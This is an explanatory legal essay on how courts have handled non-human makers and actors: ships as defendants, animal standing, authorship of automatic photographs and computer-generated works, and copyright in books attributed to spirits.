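# How courts have treated non-human creators and agents

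## What a court is asked when a non-human makes or does something

In some lawsuits, someone claims that an animal, a ship, a company, a spirit or a computer program made or did something, and a judge has to decide the legal consequences. These cases arise in unrelated areas of law, from copyright to piracy at sea.

Much of the confusion about how courts treat non-humans comes from conflating different legal questions, which can make the results look arbitrary. In 1844 the U.S. Supreme Court, in *United States v. Brig Malek Adhel*, confirmed that the government could take a merchant ship from its owners because the captain had fired on other vessels. The Court treated the ship as the offender, although the owners had known nothing about the attacks. In 2018 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western United States, threw out a copyright claim in *Naruto v. Slater*. The claim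 had been brought in the name of a crested macaque, an Indonesian monkey that had allegedly photographed itself with an unattended camera. The Supreme Court was deciding whether the government could take the ship, while the Ninth Circuit was deciding whether the monkey could sue over the picture.

### Four questions

When a non-human has made or done something, a court may have to ask:

- Did it make the work, in the sense that matters for copyright?
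- Can it own anything?
- Can someone sue it, or can the state punish it?
- Can it sue?

A court that answers yes to one of these questions need not answer yes to the others. A newborn baby can own a house and can sue a careless doctor, with an adult acting for her, but nobody can prosecute her. A ship owns nothing, but claimants can sue it. Kurki's *Legal Personhood* (2023) describes the legal position of enslaved people in the United States before the Civil War. Courts treated them as property and would not enforce their contracts, but held them responsible for crimes and allowed them to appeal convictions.

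### Persons, fictions and attribution

A legal person is anything that the law treats as able to hold rights or duties in its own name. Human beings are natural persons, while companies, cities and states are artificial ones. Lawyers in English-speaking countries sometimes use "legal person" only for companies, but *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (Alexander, Simon and Pinard, 2025) points out that a human being is a person before the law too. The paper distinguishes the two kinds by their origin. Natural persons exist whatever a legislature does, and the law only recognises them, whereas a legislature can create or abolish a company. The old Latin name for an artificial person is *persona ficta*, where *ficta* means "made" rather than "imaginary", since a company is as real as money is.

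*AI and the Law* (2025), a discussion paper from the Law Commission of England and Wales, describes legal personality as a bundle of abilities. These commonly include the abilities to own property, to acquire rights and owe obligations, to make contracts, and to sue and be sued. Different kinds of legal person can have different bundles, as companies and human beings do, so knowing that something is a legal person does not establish exactly which abilities it has.

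Alexander and colleagues quote a New York judge who wrote in 2015, in a case brought by an animal-rights group, that the law sorts entities in an "all-or-nothing" fashion. Kurki argues instead that personhood is a cluster of separable parts, so someone can be a person for one purpose and a thing for another. The history of slavery supports Kurki's view. A criminal court could convict an enslaved man and his master could sell him, which an all-or-nothing rule cannot account for. A defender of the strict view can reply that someone either has some rights or has none. That may be true, but a judge deciding a particular claim still needs to know which rights.

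A legal fiction is a statement that courts treat as true for a purpose, although everyone knows it is not literally true. Under coverture, an old common-law doctrine, a husband and wife were treated as one person. But the husband still needed his wife's consent to dispose of her land, as Kurki notes, which would make no sense if the two had really been one. Similarly, judges can call a ship an offender without believing that it meant any harm.

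Companies raise a further difficulty because a company has no body or mind and can act only through people. A legal rule then counts a person's act as the company's, which lawyers call attribution. If a purchasing manager orders a lorry, for example, the company has ordered a lorry. Lord Hoffmann gave the best-known account of attribution in *Meridian Global Funds Management Asia Ltd v The Securities Commission Co* (1995), an appeal from New Zealand to the Privy Council in London. He said there is no such thing as "the company as such", only the applicable rules. To say that a company cannot do something means that nobody's act would count as the company doing it under those rules.

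The company's own rules and the general law of agency and employers' liability usually determine whose acts count as the company's. In exceptional cases they do not settle the question, and the court has to look at the particular law and its purpose. A UK Supreme Court judge has since described the matter as an open question of whether it is appropriate, for the claim at hand, to attribute the particular director's act or state of mind to the company. The same director's knowledge may therefore count as the company's in one lawsuit and not in another. Lim (2021), a company lawyer at the National University of Singapore, counted at least seven decisions on attribution from the highest common-law courts in a decade. Most judges had followed Lord Hoffmann, and Lim complains that the approach makes results hard to predict.

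### Suing a person and suing a thing

A claim *in personam* is a claim against a person, who must pay from whatever he or she owns. A claim *in rem* is a claim against a thing, and the money normally comes out of that thing's value.

Suppose a freighter owned by a company on the other side of the world rams a fishing boat. The fisherman can sue the company *in personam*, if he can find it and bring it before a court. Or he can ask a court to arrest the freighter while it is in port. If he wins and nobody pays, the court can sell the ship and compensate him from the proceeds. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) explains that this procedure is practical because ships can do immense harm, while their owners are usually distant and hard to hold to account.

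A suit *in rem* is often named after the thing it concerns. American examples include *United States v. 422 Casks of Wine* (1828) and a 1941 action against eleven and a quarter dozen packages of Mrs. Moffat's Shoo-Fly Powders for Drunkenness. According to Alexander and colleagues, the 1828 case did not imply that the wine was at fault. They describe a suit *in rem* as a way for a court to decide what happens to a thing, with a decision that binds everyone who has an interest in it, including absent or unknown owners.

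Older judgments do not always fit that account well. *The Meteor* (1866), a decision of the federal trial court in New York, concerned a ship allegedly fitted out to attack a nation with which the United States was at peace. The court held that the suit was "solely against the vessel herself", and that it did not have to find out whether the people claiming the ship really owned it. If the procedure were meant only to reach an owner, one would expect the owner's identity to matter more.

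*The Meteor* was a forfeiture case. In a forfeiture, the state takes property because of its part in an offence. The owner loses the ship regardless of the amount of damage, whereas the fisherman can recover only his loss.

### The right to sue

Anyone who sues in a US federal court needs both constitutional and statutory standing. Constitutional standing comes from Article III of the Constitution, which limits federal courts to deciding "cases" and "controversies". The claimant must have a concrete injury, actual or imminent, that the defendant's conduct caused and that a judgment would probably remedy. A claimant has statutory standing if the relevant statute allows that claimant to sue. Congress can grant statutory standing to any claimant with a real injury, but it cannot authorize a claimant without one to sue in federal court.

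Courts have found that the Constitution allows animals to sue but that the statutes they sued under do not. *Cetacean Community v. Bush* (2004) was a suit in the name of all the world's whales, porpoises and dolphins against the US Navy's use of a powerful sonar. The Ninth Circuit saw no reason why Article III should prevent Congress from authorising a suit in an animal's name, since people already sue in the names of companies, trusts, infants and ships. But Congress had not authorised one, so the suit failed. The Endangered Species Act, for example, allows "any person" to sue, and its long definition of "person" includes companies and government agencies but not animals. The court reached the same conclusions in the macaque's case under the Copyright Act.

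A court has no power to hear a case if the claimant lacks constitutional standing. A claimant who lacks only statutory standing loses on the merits, because the statute gives them no claim.

A next friend is someone allowed to sue on behalf of a claimant who cannot conduct a lawsuit alone. Federal courts expect a next friend to be truly dedicated to the claimant's interests and to have a significant relationship with the claimant. The federal rules provide for next friends of minors and incompetent persons, but the Ninth Circuit declined to allow next friends for animals unless Congress expressly says so.

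All of this is American law. Courts in other countries apply their own tests of who may sue, and some of those tests are easier for non-humans to meet.

### The basics of copyright

Copyright is a set of exclusive rights, above all the right to make copies, in works such as books, photographs and music. It belongs first to the author, the one who originated the work. The author can sell it, so a publisher may own the copyright in a novel that nobody at the firm wrote. Owning a physical object is separate from owning a copyright. Someone who buys a letter at auction does not acquire the right to print it, and the owner of a camera does not automatically own the copyright in pictures other people take with it.

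The work must also be original. It must come from its author, not be copied from elsewhere, and show at least a little creativity. In the United States and Britain, copyright normally lasts for the author's life plus seventy years, which presupposes that the author will die.

American copyright law makes a special arrangement for companies, since they need not die. If an employee produces a work on the job, or a freelancer produces one under certain kinds of commission, it is a work made for hire, and the law treats the employer or commissioner as the author. The copyright then lasts for a fixed term of 95 years from publication or 120 years from creation, whichever ends sooner.

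The human-authorship requirement is the rule that a human being must first have created the work. Where the rule applies and no human did, nobody owns a copyright and anyone may copy the work freely. Whether a human made a picture can therefore matter a great deal to someone who hopes to sell it, even if nobody thinks an animal or machine could own anything.

### Holdings, remarks and concessions

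Much of what judges write is not binding. The holding of a case is the court's ruling on a point it had to decide to reach its result, and lower courts must follow it. A remark that the decision did not need is a *dictum* (plural *dicta*), which later judges may find persuasive but are free to ignore. A concession is a point that one side grants, so the court accepts it without examining it. Many of the famous judicial statements about non-humans are dicta or rest on concessions.

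In 1988 the Ninth Circuit wrote that the palila, an endangered Hawaiian bird, "wings its way into federal court as a plaintiff in its own right". Two trial courts relied on that sentence in 1995 when they held that the Endangered Species Act allows animals to sue. When the whales' lawyer also relied on it in *Cetacean Community v. Bush*, the judges reviewed the four published opinions in the palila's case and concluded that the sentence was a rhetorical flourish. Nobody had disputed the palila's standing, and the court had never needed to decide it, because the Sierra Club and other human-run groups had sued alongside the bird and one claimant with standing is enough.

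The boundary is not always easy to find. The same opinion quotes a view that a considered ruling on a relevant issue can bind later judges even where the result did not logically depend on it. The opinion's own passage on Article III is an example. The whales would have lost under the statutes anyway, which makes the passage look like a remark. But a court without constitutional power over a case may not go on to interpret the statutes, so the court arguably had to deal with the Constitution first. The Ninth Circuit judges in the macaque's case held that the passage bound them, although they wrote that they thought it was wrong.

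No court ever tested the owners' complete innocence, the fact that makes the *Malek Adhel* memorable. In 1841 the government's lawyers admitted in writing, "for the purposes of this case", that the owners had never contemplated or authorised the attacks. The U.S. Supreme Court's ruling that innocence does not save the ship is a holding despite this admission, but the case doesn't show how owners could prove their innocence if the government disputed it.

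Facts that a court assumes at an early stage need the same caution. The defendants in the macaque's case asked for dismissal before any trial, and at that stage American judges take the claimant's factual allegations as true. The Ninth Circuit therefore assumed, without finding, that the macaque took the photographs, and considered whether the animal could sue.

### Who brings the cases

People bring all of these cases, usually for their own ends. The whales' self-appointed lawyer made up the name "Cetacean Community". In the piracy case, the statute let the captors share in the proceeds of the ship. People for the Ethical Treatment of Animals (PETA), a campaigning organisation, sued on behalf of the macaque and then settled with the photographer. According to the ABA Journal's *Monkey has no standing to assert copyright infringement in selfie case* (2018), he agreed to give a quarter of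 his future revenue from the picture to charities for monkeys and their habitat in Indonesia.

Although the macaque was not a party to that settlement, PETA and the defendants asked the Ninth Circuit to dismiss the case and set aside the trial court's ruling. The court refused, and observed that PETA seemed to be trying to prevent publication of a decision against its institutional interests.

Published rulings are a small and unusual sample of disputes. Most disputes settle or never reach a court, and a case that reaches a published appeal is generally backed by serious money or by a cause whose supporters will pay for years of litigation. The best-known appeal ruling on animals and copyright exists only because the judges refused to dismiss the appeal after the parties settled. A tally of wins and losses in such cases therefore cannot show how an ordinary claim would fare.

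## Photographs and the unattended camera

Because copyright starts with the author, courts need to tell authors from their instruments. An instrument, such as a pen or a film camera, carries the author's choices into the work. Judges rarely had to draw this line before photography, because a pen makes only the marks that a hand makes with it. A camera also records creases and buttons that the photographer never noticed, so in the nineteenth century people could reasonably doubt whether a photographer had made a picture or had merely allowed light to make one.

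In an 1869 case about a photograph of an engraving, the English judge Colin Blackburn found it hard to say what an original photograph could be, since "all photographs are copies of some object". Cooper (2018), in *Commentary on Graves' Case*, calls his remarks on originality brief and elusive, and they settled very little.

### The portrait of Oscar Wilde

In January 1882 Napoleon Sarony, a New York photographer, made a series of portraits of Oscar Wilde. The Burrow-Giles Lithographic Company copied one of them, "Oscar Wilde, No. 18", and sold or offered for sale 85,000 copies. Sarony sued, and a judge sitting without a jury awarded him $610. The company appealed, and the U.S. Supreme Court decided the case in 1884 as *Burrow-Giles Lithographic Company v. Sarony*.

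Congress had already added photographs to the copyright statute, so the company argued that the statute was unconstitutional. The Constitution allows Congress to give "authors" exclusive rights in their "writings", and the company's lawyers said that a photograph was neither a writing nor the work of an author. They argued that a painter or engraver puts an idea into a picture, while a camera only transfers the visible features of an existing object to a plate. Whoever invented the chemicals or improved the machinery might deserve a patent, they said, but the rest of the process was manual and left no room for originality.

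The U.S. Supreme Court looked first at the early copyright statutes. In 1790 the first Congress, many of whose members had helped write the Constitution, gave copyright to maps and charts, and a later Congress added prints in 1802. The Court reasoned that if a map could be a "writing", the word could not mean only books, and read it to cover every form in which authors give visible expression to the ideas in their minds. The justices thought the early statutes had probably omitted photographs because photography did not yet exist.

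That allowed photographs in general to qualify for copyright, but the justices still had to decide whether this one had an author. They relied on the trial judge's findings that Sarony had posed Wilde, selected and arranged the costume, draperies and accessories, arranged the light and shade, and evoked Wilde's expression. He did all this before the exposure. The justices held that Sarony was the author because the picture came "entirely from his own original mental conception". The trial judge did not record who uncovered the lens, and the justices did not address the question.

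The U.S. Supreme Court's holding covers a carefully staged studio portrait and leaves open whether ordinary photographs have authors. The Court wrote that the company's account of photography as a mechanical process "may be true in regard to the ordinary production of a photograph", and that copyright would then give no protection, but it added, "On the question as thus stated we decide nothing." The justices also said that photographers who sue should have to prove their originality, because no official examines a photograph before it gets copyright, whereas examiners review an invention before it gets a patent.

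The justices also drew on *Nottage v Jackson*, an English judgment from seven months earlier about which human was the author of a photograph. The owners of the London Stereoscopic Company sent an employee to photograph the touring Australian cricket team. He went to the Oval, according to the New Zealand Herald's *Important Question of Copy Right* (1883), or to a country town, according to the American opinion. The owners registered themselves as the authors and sued a photographer named Jackson for copying the picture. They lost at trial and on appeal because the author was the employee who had taken the negative.

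Commissioning a photograph and owning the business that printed it did not make anyone its author. The senior judge, Brett, looked for the picture's "effective cause", by which he meant the person who had supervised the arrangement and positioned the players. The employee seems to have both arranged the team and taken the negative, so the court did not have to decide who the author would be if two people had split those jobs.

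Parliament later took the opposite approach. The Copyright Act 1911 treated whoever owned the negative when it was made as the author of a photograph, and the 1956 Act treated the owner of the film as the author. Such a rule would make it easy to identify the author of a photograph taken by an unattended camera, since somebody always owns the film. The Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988 abandoned this rule, and the author in Britain is now the person who creates the photograph.

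### How little creativity is enough

The U.S. Supreme Court considered originality again in *Bleistein v. Donaldson Lithographing Co.* (1903), a dispute over three circus posters. The lower courts had refused copyright, but the Supreme Court disagreed in an opinion by Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes. He wrote that people put something of themselves even into their handwriting, and that a very modest work of art contains "something irreducible, which is one man's alone". He also warned that lawyers make poor judges of artistic worth, and saw no reason to protect advertisements less than other pictures.

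The posters were lithographs, and Holmes was thinking of work done by a human hand. His reasoning nevertheless made it difficult for later judges to refuse a photograph copyright for being plain or commercial. By 1921 Learned Hand, then a trial judge in New York, had concluded that even the simplest photograph shows the personal influence of its author. This nearly answered the question left open in Sarony's case.

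The hardest facts came with a home movie. On 22 November 1963 Abraham Zapruder, a Dallas dress manufacturer, went to film President Kennedy's motorcade and recorded the assassination. *Life* magazine bought the film. Josiah Thompson then wrote a book about the shooting, illustrated with sketches copied from the frames, and the magazine's owner sued in *Time Inc. v. Bernard Geis Associates* (1968). The defendants argued that the film simply recorded what had happened. The federal trial court in New York found enough originality in Zapruder's choices, and listed them:

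- a movie camera instead of a still one
- colour film
- a telephoto lens
- the area in which to film
- the time at which to film
- the exact spot to stand, after he had tried several

Zapruder posed nobody and had no influence on the event that made his film valuable. Thompson's publisher still won, because the judge considered the sketches a fair use, meaning copying that American law permits for purposes such as scholarship and comment. The ruling on originality did not determine the result, so a strict reader could call it dictum.

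American judges have nevertheless adopted the list of choices from Zapruder. LoMonte and Reed (2025), in *Does the Name "Naruto" Ring a Bell?*, quote a New York decision from 2000 that repeats most of them and adds the angle and the lighting. They report that photographs almost always qualify for copyright. A bystander's phone picture of police arresting a terrorism suspect qualified because the photographer had recognised a newsworthy event and timed the shot. Exceptions include bare catalogue pictures of motorcycle accessories.

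The EU's Court of Justice applies a test that sounds stricter. *Painer v Standard VerlagsGmbH* (2011) concerned portraits that an Austrian freelance photographer had taken of Natascha Kampusch as a small girl, before she was kidnapped. Newspapers published them after she escaped. The court held that a portrait has copyright if it is its author's own intellectual creation, reflecting the author's personality through free and creative choices. A photographer can make those choices when preparing the shot (the background, pose and lighting), when taking it (the framing, angle and atmosphere) or afterwards (the developing technique or software). A portrait that meets this test has as much protection as any other work. Someone who sets up an automatic camera controls the preparation and may control the processing, so on this view the photographer's absence at the moment of exposure does not necessarily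 rule out copyright.

### Nobody at the shutter

Few courts have ruled on automatic cameras. One of the closest American cases is *Whyte Monkee Productions LLC et al v. Netflix INC* (2022), decided by the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Oklahoma. Timothy Sepi filmed the funeral of the husband of Joe Exotic, a zoo owner, by starting a camera on a tripod and leaving it running. Netflix used about a minute of the nearly 24-minute film in its series *Tiger King*. Sepi did not edit the film, but he had worked out the best viewpoint for the camera. The judge found some originality in the angle, lighting and framing, although Netflix won on fair use. Szynol (2025) objects that putting a camera on a tripod is no more creative than generating security footage. That seems right about leaving the camera running, but it gives little weight to Sepi's choice of viewpoint.

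In *Stebbins v. Polano* (2022), which LoMonte and Reed describe, a video-game streamer claimed copyright in a livestream that had apparently started through a mechanical error. He pointed to his facial expressions and suggested he must have pressed a key without noticing. A federal court in California rejected both arguments because he had not known he was recording and had not been trying to make a work. Physically causing the recording was therefore not enough without some intention to create something.

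Writers on security cameras sometimes cite *Southwest Casino v. Flyingman* (2008) for the view that surveillance footage has no copyright. The casino's management company sued Darrell Flyingman, governor of the Cheyenne and Arapaho Tribes, for distributing footage of the cashier's window during a campaign to recall him from office. In *Motion to Lift Stay/Motion for Summary Judgment/Motion to Dismiss*, Clare (2008) argued on the governor's behalf that there was no creativity in what, when or how the camera recorded, but a party's argument is not binding. Clare also argued that the tribes owned the footage and that the company had never registered a copyright, either of which could have defeated the claim without a ruling on creativity. According to Turtle Talk's *Copyright Infringement and RICO Case against Cheyenne-Arapaho Tribes*, a post on a Native American law blog, the judge refused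 to let the company withdraw and decided to rule on the motion.

The US Copyright Office will not register a work made by a mechanical process that runs "randomly or automatically without any creative input or intervention from a human author". A person who arranges the scene and then lets a timer release the shutter has supplied creative input. LoMonte and Reed found no litigation over ownership of doorbell-camera footage. They expect most copyright claims to such footage to fail, since the device and its mounting allow few positions and the homeowner normally picks one for security.

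In April 2019, Russia's Supreme Court said in guidance to lower courts that results that technical devices produce without creative human activity are not copyright works. It gave the example of automatic cameras that record administrative offences such as speeding. Otherwise, the court said, a work should be presumed creative until someone proves the contrary. The guidance does not address the harder case of a camera that someone has positioned for the sake of the picture.

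Other countries can protect the footage even if it isn't creative. Germany gives full copyright to photographs with enough individuality, but section 72 of its Copyright Act also gives a separate, shorter right to simple photographs. This right belongs to whoever took the picture and generally lasts fifty years from publication. German courts require only a minimum of personal intellectual effort, which excludes photocopies. Commentators generally extend the right to pictures from photo booths and satellites because someone planned and adjusted the equipment. They cite a 1989 judgment of the Berlin regional court on a satellite picture.

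British law gives copyright to films and sound recordings whether or not anyone was creative in making them. The UK government's *Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) explains that a recording of birdsong has much the same protection as a recording of music, because the aim is to reward the producer's investment. In *Hyde Park Residence v Yelland* (2000), the English Court of Appeal ruled for a security company after *The Sun* printed stills from cameras that had filmed Diana, Princess of Wales, and Dodi Fayed the day before they died. The newspaper's defences were fair dealing and the public interest, so the judges had no reason to consider whether anyone had been creative.

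American courts do not appear to have ruled on photo booths, camera traps (cameras that a passing animal sets off) or satellites. The *Nottage* question of who the author is would be hard to answer for a satellite image, because several people make decisions visible in it and none does everything Sarony did. An engineer designs the lens, an operator points the satellite, and a customer may have chosen the place and time.

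### From cameras to computers

Lawyers used the camera as their model when computers began to produce text, music and pictures. The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, traced this history in the United States in *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025), a case about an AI-generated picture. In 1966 the head of the Copyright Office told Congress that the crucial question was whether a human was basically the author, "with the computer merely being an assisting instrument". The Office adopted an explicit human-authorship rule in 1973.

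The following year Congress set up an expert commission, known as CONTU, to study new technology and copyright. In its final report, in 1978, the commission saw no reasonable basis for thinking that a computer contributes authorship: "The computer, like a camera or a typewriter, is an inert instrument". In the commission's view, a computer works only when a human activates it, directly or indirectly, and then does only what a human has directed it to do.

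That passage combines two comparisons. A typewriter prints the letters its user chooses, whereas a camera supplies detail that nobody chose, which is why Sarony's case was difficult. Even if CONTU was right that a computer cannot be an author, it does not follow that a human has made enough choices to be the author of whatever comes out. (The artist in *Allen v. Perlmutter* has since compared an AI image generator with a camera.)

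In the English case *Express Newspapers v Liverpool Daily Post* (1985), the *Daily Express* and its sister papers had run a prize competition in which readers checked their cards against grids of letters. A rival copied the grids and argued that they had no human author because a computer had produced them. Mr Justice Whitford rejected this argument, saying it was like calling a pen the author of what somebody writes with it. He considered the computer the tool of the man who had worked out the programs. The pen comparison was easy to apply here because the programmer had set the rules for every grid, even if he had not foreseen each one.

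Section 9(3) of the UK Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988 covers literary, dramatic, musical and artistic works that a computer generates "in circumstances such that there is no human author". The law treats whoever made the arrangements necessary for creating the work as its author, and copyright lasts fifty years. The minister responsible called the Act the first copyright legislation anywhere to deal specifically with artificial intelligence. According to the UK government, the provision was meant to encourage investment and also to cover outputs such as weather maps and statistical data. India, New Zealand and Hong Kong have similar rules.

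The section does not say whose arrangements count. In *Nova Productions v Mazooma Games* (2006), a dispute over a coin-operated pool game, Mr Justice Kitchin considered images that the game's computer assembled as someone played. He held that, to the extent that the images were computer-generated, their author was the designer who had devised the graphics and rules and written the program, not the player. The UK government thinks that the author of a work made with a general-purpose AI system will usually be the person who typed the prompt, who in some ways resembles the player more than the designer.

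Section 9(3) also appears to contradict itself. It covers only original works, which British courts now define as their author's own intellectual creation, with a "personal touch", and it is hard to see how a work with no human author could meet that test. The UK government doubts that a court would hold that the section can never apply, since Parliament plainly meant it to have some effect, but no case has explained what an original work without a human author would look like.

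In March 2026 the UK government proposed to remove the protection in section 9(3) unless evidence of its value emerged. Of the online respondents who answered the consultation's questions on the subject, 78% had opposed keeping it, though creative workers and companies dominated the consultation. A summer 2026 note from the law firm RPC, *UK Government's report on copyright and AI*, still described repeal as the government's preferred option, so section 9(3) remained in force at that point.

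### Is the person who sets up the device the author?

Outside the special British and German rules, a claim to an automatic photograph depends on an argument with roughly these steps:

1. The author of a picture is the human whose creative choices appear in it.
2. Those choices can all come before the exposure.
3. Setting up a camera involves such choices, including where to put it, where to point it and what will trigger it.
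4. Whatever later sets off the shutter makes no creative choices.
5. So the person who set up the camera is the author of every picture it takes.

Suppose a biologist straps a camera to a tree beside a stream, turns on the motion sensor and comes back a month later. The camera has taken 4,000 pictures. Most show moving branches, but one shows a leopard drinking at dawn.

The first step is conventional. Kaiser, Song and Frankel (2025), in *Reconciling Copyright Originality for Photography and Generative Artificial Intelligence*, also say that protection requires creative choices that show in the work, although they find this principle difficult to apply to pictures. Sarony's case supports the claim that these choices can be made before the picture is taken. LoMonte and Reed likewise think that a woman who poses her family in front of a motion-activated doorbell camera would probably own the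 copyright in the image, just as if she had used a self-timer.

The leopard also seems to have made no creative choices. Even a human who trips the sensor is unlikely to be a co-author. LoMonte and Reed consider a delivery driver who sets off a doorbell camera, and point out that joint authors under American law must intend to combine their contributions. But ruling out the driver and the leopard does not prove that the installer is the author, because a photograph can have no author.

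The third step is the doubtful one. The biologist meets the Zapruder list surprisingly well. She chose the camera, the lens, the area and the exact spot, and the camera's settings can stand in for the choice of film. Only her choice of time was much looser, a month instead of the few seconds a motorcade takes to pass. If judges merely counted choices, they would struggle to give Zapruder a copyright and refuse her one.

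Yet she made the same choices for all 4,000 pictures, so nothing she decided distinguishes the picture of the leopard from one of a moving branch. She can reply that Zapruder did not choose what happened in front of him either, and that the law requires very little creativity. That reply is good if she imagined a picture like this one, studied the tracks and placed the camera so that an animal coming to drink would stand against the water. She would then have composed everything in the photograph except the leopard, and her claim would be close to Sarony's. The reply is much weaker if she wanted to count animals and used the only tree with a clear view of the path.

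Her practical purpose should not in itself count against her, since Holmes protected advertisements and product photographers have practical aims too. The lack of alternatives weakens her claim, because a position forced by the terrain is hardly her creative choice.

She might instead argue that she picked one picture out of 4,000. American law can protect an original selection, but only as a whole, so this protection would not normally stop someone from copying a single picture. LoMonte and Reed make a similar point about a homeowner who adds a voice-over to a clip of a bear. The homeowner may own the narration, but a website that uses only the raw clip might not be copying anything protected.

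How long the photographer left the camera unattended matters less than how much of the particular picture she had decided before she left. Suppose that on the twelfth day of a month away, a branch knocks the camera sideways, and the tilt makes its picture of a leopard striking. She owns the camera and set it up, but the framing is an accident, and *Stebbins* suggests that she could not claim it as hers.

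## Books attributed to spirits

Some writers publish a book and say that a dead apostle, an angel or Jesus composed every word. They deny making any of the choices in it, whereas a photographer who leaves a camera running can at least say that nobody else chose what is in the picture.

The claimed source of a text is whoever the people involved say the words came from, and its legal author is whoever first owns the copyright. For most books these are the same person, but a court can treat a medium as the legal author of words she sincerely denies composing. Judges have had little trouble ruling out spirits as legal authors, but have found it much harder to decide which human is the author and explain why.

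### The medium and the archaeologist

Geraldine Cummins was an Irish medium, playwright and novelist who practised automatic writing, in which a spirit supposedly controls the writer's hand. She shielded her eyes with one hand, held a pencil in the other and put herself into a dreamlike state. She could then write more than 2,000 words in an hour and a half, while an assistant replaced each full sheet with a blank one. In this way she wrote a chronicle of the early Christians in the English of the sixteenth or seventeenth century, which she attributed to Cleophas, a follower of Christ who appears in Luke's Gospel.

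Frederick Bligh Bond, an archaeologist who had directed the excavations at Glastonbury Abbey, believed that automatic writing had helped him find two chapels there. He attended Cummins's sittings, took the sheets away, transcribed and punctuated them, and returned them to her, sometimes with historical notes. At some sittings he rested his fingers on the back of her hand, which only slowed the writing down. He then published extracts in a spiritualist newspaper and announced a book.

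Cummins and Bond both belonged to the Society of Authors, which tried to settle the dispute. Bellido (2026), in *Authors on the other side*, reconstructs the negotiations from letters in several archives. The two sides considered sharing ownership through a trust. Sir Arthur Conan Doyle, a committed spiritualist, then told the Society that only one of them could hold the copyright. He wrote that it should go to "the person who actually produces the script – whatever inspiration may be behind her". He also suggested that Bond had misappropriated the manuscript, which infuriated Bond. Bellido thinks this intervention made a lawsuit more likely, although Conan Doyle dreaded seeing the script "mauled about in a British Court of Law".

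Bond was also angry that Cummins would no longer sit with him. The scripts continued in much the same style without him, which weakened his claim that they depended on his help.

Cummins applied for an injunction in March 1926, and Mr Justice Eve heard the case that July. The law reports published it the following year as *Cummins v Bond*. Neither side doubted that Cleophas had communicated with them. Mathers (2020), in *Favourite Cases*, a barrister's account of the judgment, sets out Bond's defences:

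- The script had no copyright, because a psychic agent had communicated all of it "in substance and form".
- Bond's presence was necessary to produce it, and the messages were addressed to him.
- He had psychically transmitted some of the details from his own brain to Cummins's.

According to Bellido, Bond at first held that a text with no living author has no copyright, and counterclaimed for a joint copyright only after Cummins said she was the author. Lawyers often plead alternatives, but these two are hard to reconcile, because if nobody can own a spirit's message, there was no copyright for Bond to share.

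Eve said that Cleophas and Cummins almost seemed to be joint authors. But he said he could not declare anything in Cleophas's favour, since he had "no jurisdiction extending to the sphere in which he moves". He would consider only people alive when the work came into existence, and only conditions that Parliament could reasonably have had in mind when it passed the Copyright Act in 1911. He left it to others more competent than he was to decide whether the copyright really belonged to somebody "on the other side of the inevitable river".

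That left Bond and Cummins as possible owners of the copyright. Eve thought Bond was deluded in believing he had contributed to the work. Cummins had written it, and Eve treated her as a kind of translator who had put an ancient man's message into archaic English. He held that the copyright was hers.

Eve seemed to leave open whether the spirit Cleophas existed, but his refusal to consider the question almost decided the case in Cummins's favour. If she had invented Cleophas, deliberately or in her sleep, the words were hers. She could have lost her claim to them only if Cleophas was real.

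### Arguments the jokes cut short

Eve was famous for joking on the bench. He refused to read the manuscript and asked whether it was in Greek or English. When Bond's side argued that nobody could read it without Bond's help, Eve said that many of the letters he received were just as illegible. After hearing how automatic writing worked, he suggested that Cummins might take his place one day.

Bellido argues that these interruptions kept important points from being argued, above all whether an author has to be conscious. A barrister mentioned that well-known writers, such as Coleridge, had composed under the influence of opiates. Eve remarked that perhaps the author had been drinking. When someone brought up Keats's "Ode to a Nightingale", Eve said one might as well give the copyright to the nightingale.

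As evidence, Bond had Cummins's statement to a newspaper that she was unconscious while writing. In court, however, she said that she wrote with her hand and her mind. Her claim put her in a difficult position, because the more she had contributed, the less convincing she was as a medium. Eve showed no interest in the contradiction.

A full argument would probably not have changed the result. Unlike the streamer in *Stebbins*, who did not know he was recording, Cummins intended to produce a script and arranged the conditions for it, so she resembles a photographer who sets up a camera and walks away. She had less control than the photographer, who knows roughly what will be in the frame, because she said she did not know what her hand would write. But judges would be reluctant to require that an author consciously choose every word, since that rule would also threaten the copyright in poems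 that came to their authors in dreams.

Counsel also cited *Walter v Lane* (1900), in which the House of Lords had treated newspaper reporters as authors of their word-for-word reports of a politician's speeches. Bond could compare his deciphering and punctuating with the reporters' work. The comparison fits Cummins at least as well, since she took down the words.

The *Dundee Courier* joked that Eve had missed a chance to raise money for the Treasury, because the Crown would have inherited the copyright if Cleophas had been the author and had left no heirs.

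### Disclaiming one's own book

A medium attracts readers by saying that someone more interesting wrote the book. The statement can become a nuisance in a lawsuit.

In 1917 Emily Grant Hutchings, a journalist from St. Louis, published *Jap Herron*, a novel she said Mark Twain, who had died in 1910, dictated to her through a ouija board. According to Techdirt's *Copyright History*, Harper & Brothers had a contract to publish all of Twain's works and owned his pen name as a trademark. Harper argued that if Twain had written the novel, his estate owned it and Harper had the right to publish it. If he hadn't, Hutchings was using his name to sell her own work. She and her publisher tried to get around this by printing Twain's picture on the cover instead of his name, but the introduction named him as the author.

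Harper sued, and Hutchings and her publisher withdrew the book before any court ruled. Eve's later approach would have made Hutchings the author. That would have defeated Harper's copyright claim but helped its trademark claim, because a court that attributed the novel to Hutchings could hardly accept that Twain's name and picture correctly identified its author.

In 1941, a court ruled on a writer's disclaimer of authorship. Frederick Spencer Oliver had begun *A Dweller on Two Planets* in 1884, when he was about eighteen. In the preface, he called himself the "amanuensis" (a secretary who takes dictation) of a spirit named Phylos the Thibetan and wrote that he did not believe himself to be the author. He took out the copyright as the book's proprietor. The copyright's later owners sued the Saint Germain Foundation over another book, in which a writer named King also received messages from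 the spirit world.

Judge Dawkins dismissed the claim in *Oliver v. Saint Germain Foundation* (1941). He asked how anyone who accepted Oliver's story could call King's less truthful, since the spirits might have chosen to use both men. He wrote that the law "deals with realities" and does not recognise transfers of legal rights by spirits. But he also held that someone who sells a book as fact may not change that position "for profit in a law suit".

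Copyright does not protect facts, so by insisting that the events had happened, Oliver left other writers free to use them. If he had sold his adventures as a novel, copyright might have protected the invented plot as well as the wording. The owners did not complain that King had copied words, style or arrangement, so they had little left to sue over.

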